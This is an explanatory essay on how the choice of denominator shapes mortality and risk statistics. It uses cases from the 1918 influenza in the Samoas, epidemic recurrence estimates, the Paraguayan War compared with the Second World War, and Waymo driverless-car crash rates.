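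Tripp and Sawchuk (2023), in *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic*, report that mortality varied fiftyfold across the Pacific islands. Western Samoa, which New Zealand administered, lost about 22% of its people. American Samoa, which was a short voyage to the east and run by the US Navy, quarantined arriving ships and had no influenza deaths. The people of the two territories were closely related and lived in similar ways, so biology is unlikely to explain the difference.

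Even if the pandemic killed 5.3% of humanity, Western Samoa's death rate was four times the world average. Its 8,400 deaths were 0.00044% of the world population, so leaving them out of any of the competing estimates of the world toll would not change the rounded world share.

### Were American Samoans exposed?

American Samoa is a difficult case because ships could have brought influenza there, but quarantine stopped them. The table shows the results with and without its roughly 8,000 inhabitants in the exposed population.

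| Who counts as exposed | Exposed population | Exposed death rate | Reach | World share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Samoa only | 38,000 | 22% | 0.0020% | 0.00044% |
| Both Samoas | 46,000 | 18% | 0.0024% | 0.00044% |

Whether American Samoans count as exposed doesn't affect the share of the world's population that died. Excluding them shows the benefit of quarantine as a smaller exposed population, while including them shows it as a lower death rate among the exposed.

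It makes more sense to count American Samoa's people as exposed, because without the quarantine the virus would very probably have arrived, as it did in Western Samoa. If the exposed population left out every place that kept a disease away, its death rate would be useless for judging how well protection worked. The same reasoning applies to Rotuma, which also stopped its shipping. But an island where no ship called during the pandemic was not part of the exposed population, since its people were safe without doing anything.

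A health official who wants to know how deadly influenza is after it arrives still needs the 22% figure, which is the death rate in an unprotected population. Averaging it with the rate in a protected population would understate the danger to a port without quarantine. The clearest solution is to report the rates separately, as 22% for Western Samoa and zero for American Samoa, and to say that quarantine caused the difference.

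### A world index of epidemics

Marani and colleagues write their measure of an epidemic's severity, which they call intensity, as:

**i = s ÷ (d × S₀)**

Here s is the number of deaths, d is the duration in years, and S₀ is the world population when the epidemic began. The figure for the 1918 pandemic, 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year, corresponds to about 32 million deaths over three years.

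The dataset's 395 epidemics start in 1600, too late to include the Black Death, which was more than twice as intense. They stop at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments cut many later epidemics short. Death tolls exist for 182 of the 395. Another 108 are known to have killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and for the other 105 only the dates are known.

To estimate how often very intense epidemics occur, they fitted a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians use for extreme events such as floods. Above a threshold of 0.001 deaths per 1,000 people per year, the curve is:

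**H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113]^(−1/1.40)**

H(i) is the probability that an epidemic, once it occurs, has an intensity of at least i. The 0.38 is the share of the 395 epidemics whose intensity was above the threshold. The 0.0113 sets the scale of the curve, and the 1.40 sets how slowly the probability falls as intensity rises.

For the 1918 pandemic, i is 5.7, so the expression in square brackets is about 707. Raising it to the power −1/1.40 gives 0.0092, and multiplying that by 0.38 gives 0.0035. About one epidemic in 285 would therefore be at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic. At such high intensities, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

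The yearly probability also depends on how many epidemics begin each year. This number varied greatly over the centuries, so Marani and colleagues calculated the probability separately for each 20-year period. For the present-day probability, they used the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019.

### The correction to the recurrence estimate

The 2021 estimate of 400 years between epidemics as intense as the 1918 pandemic was wrong. *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021) holds the data and code. According to its description, a revised version of the code corrects an error and changes the probability estimates. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023.

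| Estimate | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval today | 400 years | 877 years |
| 95% interval | 332–489 years | 730–1,081 years |
| Chance in any given year | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Chance over a century at that rate | 22% | 11% |
| Average interval around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |

The fitted curve is the same in both versions, so the error must have affected the step from the curve to the yearly probabilities. The corrected yearly chance of 0.11% implies about one new epidemic every three years, since 0.33 epidemics a year times 0.35% is about 0.11%.

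The correction also missed a figure in the article's summary for general readers, which still gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. The corrected text gives 17%. Both percentages are for a hypothetical COVID-19 with no lockdowns or other controls and eight times as many deaths.

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Marani and colleagues produced it by varying each recorded intensity at random by up to 50% in either direction. For 1918, this gives a range of 16–48 million deaths, which excludes both of Johnson and Mueller's figures. The interval also does not allow for the possibility that a differently shaped curve would describe the rarest epidemics better.

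The choice among estimates of the 1918 death toll therefore also affects the forecast. The next table uses the same fitted curve and three-year duration but varies the number of deaths, which changes what counts as an epidemic "at least as intense as 1918".

| Deaths in 1918–1920 | Intensity (per 1,000 per year) | Average interval today |
|---|---|---|
| 17.4 million | 3.1 | about 570 years |
| 32 million | 5.7 | 877 years |
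| 50 million | 8.9 | about 1,200 years |
| 100 million | 17.8 | about 2,000 years |

A higher estimate of the death toll makes the 1918 pandemic more severe and, according to this curve, a repeat less likely. A shorter assumed duration has a similar effect. Most of the deaths fell within four months, and treating the pandemic as a one-year event would triple its intensity without changing the death toll.

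### Expected deaths per year

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, also divided deaths by the world population, but they did so to estimate the world's average annual loss from pandemic influenza. They measured severity, s, in extra deaths per 10,000 people per year and put 1918 at 110 or more, based on at least 20 million deaths among 1.83 billion people. They thought the true rate was probably much higher, because 14 million deaths in India would otherwise be about 70% of the world toll.

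Their exceedance curve gives the probability that a pandemic of at least severity s occurs in a given year:

**r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^(−[1 + 1/(1 − f)])**

The value of m sets the scale, and f sets how slowly the probability falls. With their estimate of f = −2, the formula simplifies to (1 + 3ms)^(−4/3). The area under this curve is the expected severity in an average year. As a simpler example, a 1% yearly chance of a 100-unit pandemic has an expected severity of one unit, or 800,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people.

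Fan and colleagues estimated an expected severity of 0.93 units from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones, which together equal about 720,000 deaths a year at the 2015 population. In most years deaths would be far lower, because about 95% of the expected deaths come from rare, severe pandemics. High-income countries account for only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths, and lower-middle-income countries for 390,000.

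On the curve that Fan and colleagues used, a tenfold increase in severity eventually makes a pandemic about 22 times as rare, compared with five times on the curve that Marani and colleagues used. The area under the first curve is therefore finite, but the area under the second is infinite. The second curve can still give the probability of exceeding a given intensity, but calculating expected deaths from it requires an upper limit, which is justified because no epidemic can kill more people than exist.

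They also disagree about frequency. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 occurs every 100–200 years, and report that their own models gave similar values. Part of the gap between this range and 877 years arises because the estimates define a repeat of 1918 differently. The estimate Fan and colleagues cite is for a pandemic that kills 21–33 million people in total at the 2015 population, whereas an intensity of 5.7 per 1,000 in a world of 8 billion means about 46 million deaths a year.

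### An epidemic that kills a fifth of an island

If a new disease killed a fifth of an island's 40,000 people within a year, those 8,000 deaths would have an intensity of 0.001 per 1,000 per year in a world of 8 billion. That is exactly the threshold of Marani and colleagues' curve and 1/5,700 of the intensity of the 1918 pandemic. The table shows how the intensity would change if the disease reached more people and remained equally deadly.

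| Exposed population | Deaths in one year | Exposed death rate | Intensity (per 1,000 per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (the island) | 8,000 | 20% | 0.001 |
| 80 million (1% of the world) | 16 million | 20% | 2 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1.6 billion | 20% | 200 |

The intensity rises by a factor of 200,000 although the disease is no more lethal in the last row than in the first. The data set assigns no exact intensity to epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, so the same epidemic on a smaller island would appear on the curve only as one of the many too small to measure, along with diseases that killed a few thousand people in a country of millions. Even Western Samoa's losses in 1918 would have been counted this way if they had been a separate epidemic.

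World population is the right denominator for estimating expected global deaths. Ten thousand deaths add the same amount to the global toll whether they occur on one island or across a continent, and a government that contributes to a worldwide vaccine fund needs to know how many deaths to expect in total. Using world population also lets researchers compare an epidemic in 1700 with one today, when the population is more than ten times as large.

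The index is a poor guide to how dangerous a new pathogen is to the people it infects. The Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 in West Africa killed about 11,300 people. Averaged over three years, that is about 0.0005 deaths per 1,000 people worldwide per year, or half the threshold. Yet Ebola killed about 40% of the people known to have caught it. Its intensity was low because it infected few people, partly due to its spread through close contact and partly due to containment by health workers.

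An analyst assessing a newly discovered disease needs separate estimates of the death rate among people exposed and of how far the disease could spread. The death rate from the first outbreak may be too high for other places, as the measles death rate on Rotuma was, but a low death toll as a share of the world's population early on doesn't show that the disease is mild. In the first days after influenza reached Western Samoa, the deaths there were a negligible fraction of the world's population, but American Samoa still had good reason to turn ships away.

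## The Paraguayan War and the Second World War

War reaches most people because of the state they belong to, so researchers who compare wars often treat the populations of the fighting states as the exposed population. But whether a state is fighting can be a poor measure of the danger to its people. Brazil had 41 million people when it joined the Second World War, and fewer than 2,000 of them died in it. Portugal stayed neutral, but the Japanese occupation of its colony in East Timor killed at least 40,000 of about 450,000 inhabitants.

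### Severity, intensity and prevalence

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared the wars of the past two centuries in *Only the Dead* (2019). Mogensen (2021), in *Is War Declining?*, sets out the three measures used in that debate:

- **severity** = battle deaths
- **intensity** = battle deaths ÷ belligerent population
- **prevalence** = battle deaths ÷ world population

The belligerent population is the combined pre-war population of the states fighting the war. Prevalence is battle deaths as a share of world population, and it equals intensity multiplied by the belligerents' share of world population.

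The Second World War has the highest severity of any war. By intensity, Braumoeller ranks it below the Paraguayan War of 1864–1870, the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s, and the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s. The Iran–Iraq War's position is doubtful because, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm*, the Correlates of War data Braumoeller uses overstate its battle deaths by at least a factor of two.

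### The dispute over Paraguay's losses

Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, went to war with Brazil in 1864, and Argentina and Uruguay soon joined the Brazilian side. López fought on until Brazilian troops killed him in 1870. By then, cholera, smallpox and hunger had killed many civilians as well as soldiers.

Nobody counted the dead, so historians estimate Paraguay's population loss, which here also includes refugees and prisoners still in Brazil.

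In 1988 the historian Vera Blinn Reber argued that Paraguay could not have lost more than 18% of its people. Whigham and Potthast (1999), in *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, put the loss at 60–69% after an army officer came across an 1870 census in the defence ministry's archive. The census listed 116,351 people, and Whigham and Potthast added 25,000–50,000 for places that had sent no returns. For the pre-war figure, they corrected an 1846 census for missing parishes and projected it to 1864.

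The geographer Jan Kleinpenning preferred a count of 221,079 people from January 1873, published in a German reference work. In Kleinpenning (2002), *Strong Reservations about "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, that count implies a loss of about half the population using Whigham and Potthast's pre-war estimate, and about a quarter using Reber's.

| Estimate | Population before | Population after | Loss |
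|---|---|---|---|
| Reber, upper limit | 318,000 | 261,000 | 18% |
| Kleinpenning, with Reber's pre-war figures | 292,000–318,000 | 221,000 | 24–31% |
| Kleinpenning, preferred | 389,000–457,000 | 221,000 | 43–52% |
| Whigham and Potthast | 420,000–450,000 | 141,000–166,000 | 60–69% |

Both post-war counts have weaknesses. Reber (2002) objects in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"* that the 1870 census is complete for only 30 of the 95 districts that existed in 1864, and that the other 65 had held 60% of the population. She thinks refugees may have fled to some of those 65. Whigham and Potthast (2002) reply in *Refining the Numbers* that many of the "missing" districts were temporary camps or appeared in the census under another name, and that most Paraguayans lived in the central area, which the census covered well.

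Reber's objection is not enough to support the 18% limit. The 30 complete districts had 77,898 people in 1870. If they had held 40% of the pre-war population and the rest of the country shrank at the same rate, Paraguay had about 195,000 people left. Reber's own range for 1864, based on household sizes, is 292,000–370,000, so the loss would be 33–47%. It could be as low as 18% only if the missing districts had kept a far larger share of their people than the others.

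The evidence for the 1873 census is second-hand. Whigham and Potthast found no mention of it in Paraguayan newspapers, and district chiefs did not mention it to a British geographer who asked them about their populations soon afterwards. Kleinpenning points out that its age structure closely matches that of the 1870 census, with children making up 39% of the population in one and 38% in the other. This match supports the proportions in both counts but not either total.

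Later censuses provide another check. In 1887 the head of Paraguay's statistics office raised the previous year's count from 239,774 to 329,645 to correct for people it had missed. Whigham and Potthast suspect that the government wanted to impress foreign investors. But the uncorrected count was probably too low, because the population would have had to grow by 5.7% a year from 1886 to reach the 490,719 people counted in the 1899 census.

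The population would have had to grow by 3.8% a year for 29 years to get from Whigham and Potthast's upper figure for 1870 to the 1899 total. *Revisão e algumas contribuições ao debate da demografia paraguaia*, a Brazilian review of the debate, notes that the highest rate Reber found elsewhere in the Americas in the 19th century was about 2.7%. Whigham and Potthast reply that births must have been unusually frequent in a country with four or five women for every man and an occupying army. Having so many women can raise births per head, but growth of 3.8% a year for three decades is hard to believe without heavy immigration.

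Working backwards from the 1899 census, assuming growth of 2.7% a year, gives a population of about 227,000 in 1870. That is 46–50% below Whigham and Potthast's pre-war estimate, so the traditional view that Paraguay lost about half its population is the most plausible. This conclusion depends on their pre-war estimate. The same calculation with Reber's range for 1864 gives a loss of 22–39%.

### One war, four countries

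The allies had far more people than Paraguay. Brazil had about 9 million, Argentina 1.7 million and Uruguay 0.3 million. Commonly quoted death tolls are 100,000 for Brazil, 10,000 for Argentina and 800 for Uruguay. The table adds these deaths, about 111,000 in total, to each of three estimates of Paraguay's loss and divides the sums by the populations at the start of the war, with a world population of 1.3 billion.

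| Paraguay's loss | Share of Paraguay | Total for all four countries | Share of all four countries | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 (Reber, upper limit) | 18% | 168,000 | 1.5% | 0.013% |
| 214,000 (Kleinpenning, middle) | 49% | 325,000 | 2.8% | 0.025% |
| 309,000 (Whigham and Potthast, highest) | 69% | 420,000 | 3.7% | 0.032% |

Paraguay lost about half its people, while Brazil lost 1.1%, Argentina 0.6% and Uruguay 0.3%. The middle estimate for all four countries combined is 2.8%, which doesn't represent the loss in any of them. It is much closer to Brazil's figure than to Paraguay's because Brazil had nearly four fifths of the combined population.

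Even Paraguay's national figure averages over large local differences. In the 1870 census, women between childhood and old age outnumbered men four to one. In Luque, where López had moved the capital and where many displaced people gathered, there were about twenty women for every man.

### The Second World War by the same fractions

The Second World War killed about 70 million people, including those who died of famine and disease, when the world population was 2.3 billion. That is 3% of humanity, well below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. About 17 million of the dead, or 0.7% of humanity, were soldiers killed in battle.

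The main belligerent states had about 1.3 billion people, more than a third of them in China. Battle deaths were 1.3% of that population and all deaths 5.4%.

In the Second World War, Poland lost about 6 million of its 35 million people, or 17%, while the United States lost 0.3%. Whigham and Potthast compare Paraguay with the Soviet Union, whose 27 million deaths they put at just over 10% of its population. Dividing those deaths by the 196 million people who lived there in 1941 gives 14%.

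The risk of death also varied widely among Polish citizens, because the German authorities chose whom to kill by ancestry as well as nationality. German forces and their collaborators murdered about 3 million of Poland's 3.3 million Jews, roughly 90%. Among other Polish citizens, about 3 million of nearly 32 million died, or 9%. The national figure of 17% combines these two very different death rates.

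### When the wars change places

The next table compares the two wars on each measure. For the Paraguayan War, the battle deaths are the commonly quoted tolls, including 200,000 for Paraguay. The figures for all deaths in that war use Kleinpenning's middle estimate.

| Measure | Paraguayan War | Second World War | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 311,000 | 17 million | Second World War |
| Prevalence | 0.024% | 0.7% | Second World War |
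| Intensity | 2.7% | 1.3% | Paraguayan War |
| All deaths ÷ belligerent population | 2.8% | 5.4% | Second World War |
| All deaths ÷ one heavily hit country | 49% (Paraguay) | 17% (Poland) | Paraguayan War |

Battle deaths in the Second World War were about thirty times as large a share of the world's population as those in the Paraguayan War, but only half as large a share of the belligerents' populations. The two comparisons differ because the Paraguayan War involved less than 1% of the world's people, while the Second World War involved more than half.

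The order changes again when the numerator includes civilian deaths. Soldiers killed in battle were about a quarter of the dead in the Second World War, so counting all deaths roughly quadruples its share. The Paraguayan War's share hardly changes, because its supposed battle deaths must already include many civilians. Paraguay had about 205,000 men and boys before the war, and tens of thousands were alive in 1870, so it could not have lost 200,000 soldiers.

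A stricter count could therefore reverse the ranking by intensity. Estimates of Brazil's military deaths range from about 24,000 to 165,000. If Brazil lost 24,000 soldiers and Paraguay 80,000, the war's intensity would be 1.0%, below that of the Second World War. The comparison between Paraguay and Poland is more secure, because Paraguay's loss would be no higher than Poland's only under an estimate near or below Reber's upper limit. Choosing the worst-hit country means selecting the population after the deaths are known, though the country's borders existed beforehand.

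Braumoeller's forecasts also use intensity. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, he estimates that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has about a 1% chance of exceeding the intensity of every international war in the past two centuries. Such a war need not be a world war, since two countries of 5 million people each would match the Paraguayan War's 2.7% with 270,000 battle deaths.

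### Colonial subjects

Including the belligerent powers' colonies raises the belligerent population of the Second World War from about 1.3 billion to 1.9 billion. This lowers the war's intensity from 1.3% to 0.9%. It also lowers the share for all deaths from 5.4% to 3.7% of the belligerent population, which equals the highest estimate for the Paraguayan War.

Data sets handle colonies in different ways. The population figures in *World Codebook*, for example, exclude colonies that do not border the ruling country. That would leave out the roughly 380 million people of British India, which sent about 2.5 million soldiers to the war, and the 70 million people of the Dutch East Indies, where hunger and forced labour killed millions under Japanese occupation.

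If the fraction is meant to measure all deaths, the denominator should include colonial subjects, because many of them are in the toll of 70 million. If it is meant to measure how willing states were to sacrifice their own citizens, there is a case for excluding colonial subjects, since they had no say in the decision to fight, but then the numerator must exclude their deaths too.

Political status also determines which wars enter the data. WeSIS's *Country codes* explains that, for the years before 1920, Correlates of War counted a place as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions of sufficient rank. Uruguay fell short of that population in 1864, and so did Paraguay on every estimate in the table of its losses. A strict reading of the rule would therefore exclude Paraguay, the country the war devastated, from the war's participants.

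Spagat and colleagues note that the project's interstate list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. Britain and France did not recognise most of the governments there, so wars of colonial conquest do not appear as wars between states. A newer data set, Project Mars, drops the recognition requirement and lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, compared with 95 in the older one.

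### A distant ally

Correlates of War's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) counts a state as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle-related deaths. The state's whole population then enters the denominator, however little the state fights.

Suppose two countries, each with 5 million people, fight a war in which 200,000 soldiers die in total, an intensity of 2%. A distant ally with 90 million people then sends 1,000 soldiers, who guard a port far from the front and all come home.

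| | Before the ally joins | After the ally joins |
|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Belligerent population | 10 million | 100 million |
| Intensity | 2% | 0.2% |
| Belligerents' share of a world of 2 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| Prevalence | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The intensity falls by 90% even though the war is just as dangerous for everyone in it. If the ally had sent 999 soldiers, the intensity would have stayed at 2%. Prevalence does not change, because the fall in intensity exactly offsets the rise in the belligerents' share of humanity.

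Brazil's entry into the Second World War had a much smaller effect, because its 41 million people were only about 3% of the belligerent population. The problem is more serious when a large country joins a small war. Analysts can avoid it by reporting a rate for each country, or by counting only people in the regions that armies, bombers or blockades could reach. The second option needs much more information about where people lived and how the war affected them.

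### Civilians in a measure of battle deaths

Intensity divides soldiers' deaths by a population that is mostly civilian. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, mentions dividing by the number of military personnel instead. Both figures would then cover only soldiers, and the result would show how dangerous the war was for them. But this measure would leave out civilians, who were most of the people killed in the Second World War.

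Battle deaths are the usual numerator because armies keep better records of their own dead than anyone keeps of civilian deaths. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses a wider definition of battle deaths than some, which includes civilians killed in combat. It would count people killed in the fighting for a city, but not those who starved in a siege or died in an extermination camp. The Correlates of War project also excludes one-sided massacres, which it treats as a different phenomenon from war.

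Counts of battle deaths can leave out most of the people a war killed. Spagat and colleagues contrast the tens of millions of deaths in the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China with the roughly 100,000 deaths in action that Project Mars records for it. A ranking by battle deaths can therefore put a war between two disciplined armies above one that killed many times more people through famine.

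It is also unclear whether battle deaths miss a larger share of the dead now than they used to. Mogensen describes a widely repeated claim that the civilian share of war deaths rose from about 5% in the early 20th century to 80–90% by the 1990s. A critic of the claim found that civilians were only about 40% of the dead in the Bosnian war of 1991–1995. If the civilian share has risen at all, falling battle deaths exaggerate any decline in the danger of war.

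### The case for dividing by everyone

Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over history, divides a war's deaths by the world's population to get the risk to a person picked at random from humanity. Spagat and colleagues credit the same reasoning to Bethany Lacina, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bruce Russett, who in 2006 used battle deaths per head of world population to compare the risk of dying in battle in different periods.

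This measure is practical because it doesn't depend on who formally joined a war and lets researchers add up several wars in the same year without counting any population twice. By this standard, Pinker ranks the Second World War ninth among the deadliest events in history. Mogensen cites a calculation that also divides deaths by duration, which makes the war the deadliest event of the past thousand years.

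Braumoeller objects that population growth in countries at peace lowers the share of the world's population that a war kills. If the Paraguayan War were repeated today with the same 325,000 deaths, it would kill 0.004% of the world's 8.2 billion people, compared with 0.025% in the 1860s. The war would be no less destructive, and the governments fighting it would be no more restrained.

The lower figure is still correct for a person picked at random, because more people now live far from any given war. The objection applies when somebody uses the fall as evidence that states have become more peaceful. Braumoeller accepted that people who care about war as a worldwide health problem should divide by world population, but he studied war as organised behaviour.

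Intensity has a milder form of the same weakness, since population growth in the fighting countries lowers it too. Mogensen cites a study by Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, who found that larger communities, whether or not they are states, lose a smaller share of their people to violence between groups. The pattern held even for chimpanzees. A large country can therefore have a lower death rate without being any less warlike.

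*Is War Less Deadly?* finds no clear trend since 1816 in total battle deaths per war, but a decline relative to world population. Its "world" consists of the countries that Correlates of War recognises as states, so the denominator grows when a country is added to the list as well as when populations grow. Part of the decline may therefore come from changes in which countries are recognised.

The choice of denominator has affected the debate over whether war declined after 1950. In an earlier study, Spagat and Van Weezel found evidence that wars became smaller only when they divided battle deaths by world population. Using the Project Mars data, Spagat and colleagues found that wars, including large ones, became much less frequent after 1950, even when they measured size by the absolute number of deaths. Dividing by world population strengthened that result.

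### Four centuries of war deaths

American defence officials have used war deaths as a share of world population to argue that nuclear weapons made war less deadly. A chart from the 1990s showed this share since 1600, with a very low bar for the decades after 1945. The Pentagon's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* included a similar chart. *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* (2022), an analysis from Johns Hopkins University, reports a failed attempt to recreate both charts from their stated sources.

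The charts also gave each century before 1900 a single bar but divided the 20th century into shorter periods. If war killed 0.02% of humanity every year, a bar for a century would show 2% and a bar for a decade 0.2%, even though the danger was the same. Like the figures for the third plague pandemic, each long bar divides many years of deaths by a single population figure.

The Johns Hopkins team rebuilt the series with a separate figure for each year. They spread each war's deaths evenly over its duration and divided each year's share by an estimate of that year's world population. They did this with two databases of war deaths that go back to 1600, to see how much the results depended on the data.

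The rebuilt series is still much lower after 1945 than in the first half of the 20th century. But the post-war level is similar to those of several long periods before the First World War, and sometimes slightly higher. Uneven time periods therefore partly explain the very low final bar in the earlier charts. The team did not try to settle whether nuclear weapons prevented wars, since a record of deaths can't show what would have happened without those weapons.

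Their finding that the post-war decades were not unusual is also uncertain. The databases disagree widely about death tolls and contain few wars before 1800 outside Europe, North America and Asia. Adding the missing wars would raise the figures for earlier centuries and make the period after 1945 look more peaceful.

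## Crashes of driverless cars

A driverless taxi can injure only people on or near the roads where it runs. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Someone who spent those years in rural Maine was never exposed to these cars, so neither the world population nor the US population is a good denominator for measuring their danger.

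Even within the cities where driverless cars operate, researchers usually divide crashes by miles driven instead of by people, because every mile is another chance to crash. If a fleet doubles its mileage and drives as well as before, it will have about twice as many crashes. A rate per resident would make its driving look twice as bad, while a rate per mile would stay about the same. Researchers can also compare the rate per mile with the rate for human drivers.

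Mileage is a poor measure of how many people outside the car are exposed to it. A mile on an empty street counts the same as a mile past a school at closing time. When a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, the crash counted in the numerator, but the denominator didn't account for how many children were walking there.

A rate per mile also doesn't show whether the cars add traffic. The net effect on crashes depends on which trips the service replaces, so Waymo is wrong to argue that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% for crashes to increase. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so replacing a human-driven trip reduces expected crashes unless the driverless trip takes more than 5.6 times as many miles. A trip that nobody would otherwise have made adds some risk, however little it adds to total mileage.

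### Three kinds of US data

California has long required companies that test driverless cars on its public roads to report their mileage and disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why these reports cannot be used to rank companies by safety. Companies choose their own routes and testing strategies, so one that tests on difficult streets may record more disengagements than one that stays on quiet roads. The reports also leave out driving in other states and on private roads. California has since widened its reporting rules, which makes it harder to compare years.

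Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, and NHTSA warns that a company with more crashes may simply have more cars covering more miles.

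The crash counts also need correcting. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents. After excluding incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, they judged 78% of the rest too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, so later counts are not comparable with earlier ones.

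Studies that match crashes to miles driven avoid the main weakness of the federal reports, but they depend on companies to provide the mileage. No national rule requires companies to do so, and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough for a detailed comparison.

### Waymo's crash rates

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, studied the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles. They found large reductions in crash rates compared with human drivers, but based on only 4 crashes with reported injuries and 15 with police reports. The 95% interval for the reduction in injury crashes ran from 44% to 96%.

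The table compares their results with newer ones. All rates are crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Study | Miles | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.14 million, to October 2023 | Any injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | −80% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.14 million, to October 2023 | Police-reported | 2.1 | 4.68 | −55% |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
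| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

A peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, the largest reduction of any type.

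Waymo's figures to June 2026 show the same pattern. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with Waymo's 15. The corresponding numbers are 93 and 7 for crashes with pedestrians, 65 and 9 for cyclists, and 43 and 8 for motorcyclists. The reduction was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes. Better automated driving can do less to prevent a car from being hit from behind than to prevent it from hitting the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often.

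Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as expected from human drivers. But these crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of those expected from human drivers, so without mileage data the cars would seem prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports, but it can't give rates because it lacks mileage data.

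### Matching the human drivers

An earlier analysis concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. Kusano and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in what counted as a crash. Waymo had to report almost any contact that caused damage, which came to 16.5 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. The human rate of 4.1 was a national average that included only crashes reported to the police. For San Francisco drivers, with an estimate of unreported crashes added, the human rate is 10.5. Waymo's rate is then about 1.6 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. In about half of Waymo's collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

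The choice of area also matters. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, so Waymo finds a 90% reduction and Teoh and colleagues find 76%. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues find a reduction of only 35%.

Most of the gap between the two human rates comes from the different areas they cover. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urbanised area, whereas Waymo started from San Francisco county, where the police-recorded rate in the 2023 study was already 3.98. Waymo then added an estimate of unreported injuries and gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The county is the better match for cars that mainly served the city, but the correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate and may be wrong for San Francisco.

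Both comparisons leave out freeways, and neither adjusts for the time of day. Waymo's five areas also get little snow, so the results may not apply to a city such as Minneapolis.

Driverless cars can also crash with nobody inside, as in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered police-reportable. A human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries doesn't come from better driving. Empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, also fell by 82%.

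### Crashes per mile and per resident

Lin and colleagues argue that a count of failures reflects both how a system behaves and how many opportunities it had to fail (section "The Denominator Defines the Question"). A comparison therefore has no clear meaning without a stated exposure. Waymo's rate and mileage imply about 182 injury crashes through June 2026, and the next table divides that count by three denominators. The populations are rounded, and the crash count is a total since 2020, not a yearly figure.

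| Denominator | Size | Injury crashes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 0.67 per million miles | How does the driving compare with that of humans? |
| Residents of the five main cities | 8 million | 23 per million people | How common have these crashes been where the cars run? |
| US residents | 340 million | 0.5 per million people | How much do they add to injuries nationwide? |

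A city planning its ambulance service needs the rate per resident, while a regulator deciding whether the software drives well enough needs the rate per mile. The rate per resident also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Counting everyone in the five metropolitan areas, about 32 million people, lowers it from 23 to about 6.

The heading overstates the role of the denominator. The claim that Waymo crashed four times as often used miles for both groups, but it was wrong because it counted different kinds of crashes for each. Lin and colleagues do cover such problems elsewhere. They propose an "evaluation contract", in which analysts state the outcome, exposure, driving conditions and comparison group before they interpret the data. This would have made the disagreement over which human rate to use for San Francisco easy to see, though it would not have settled it. They also point out that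 Waymo has a conflict of interest, because it has both the best data for judging its cars and a stake in the result.

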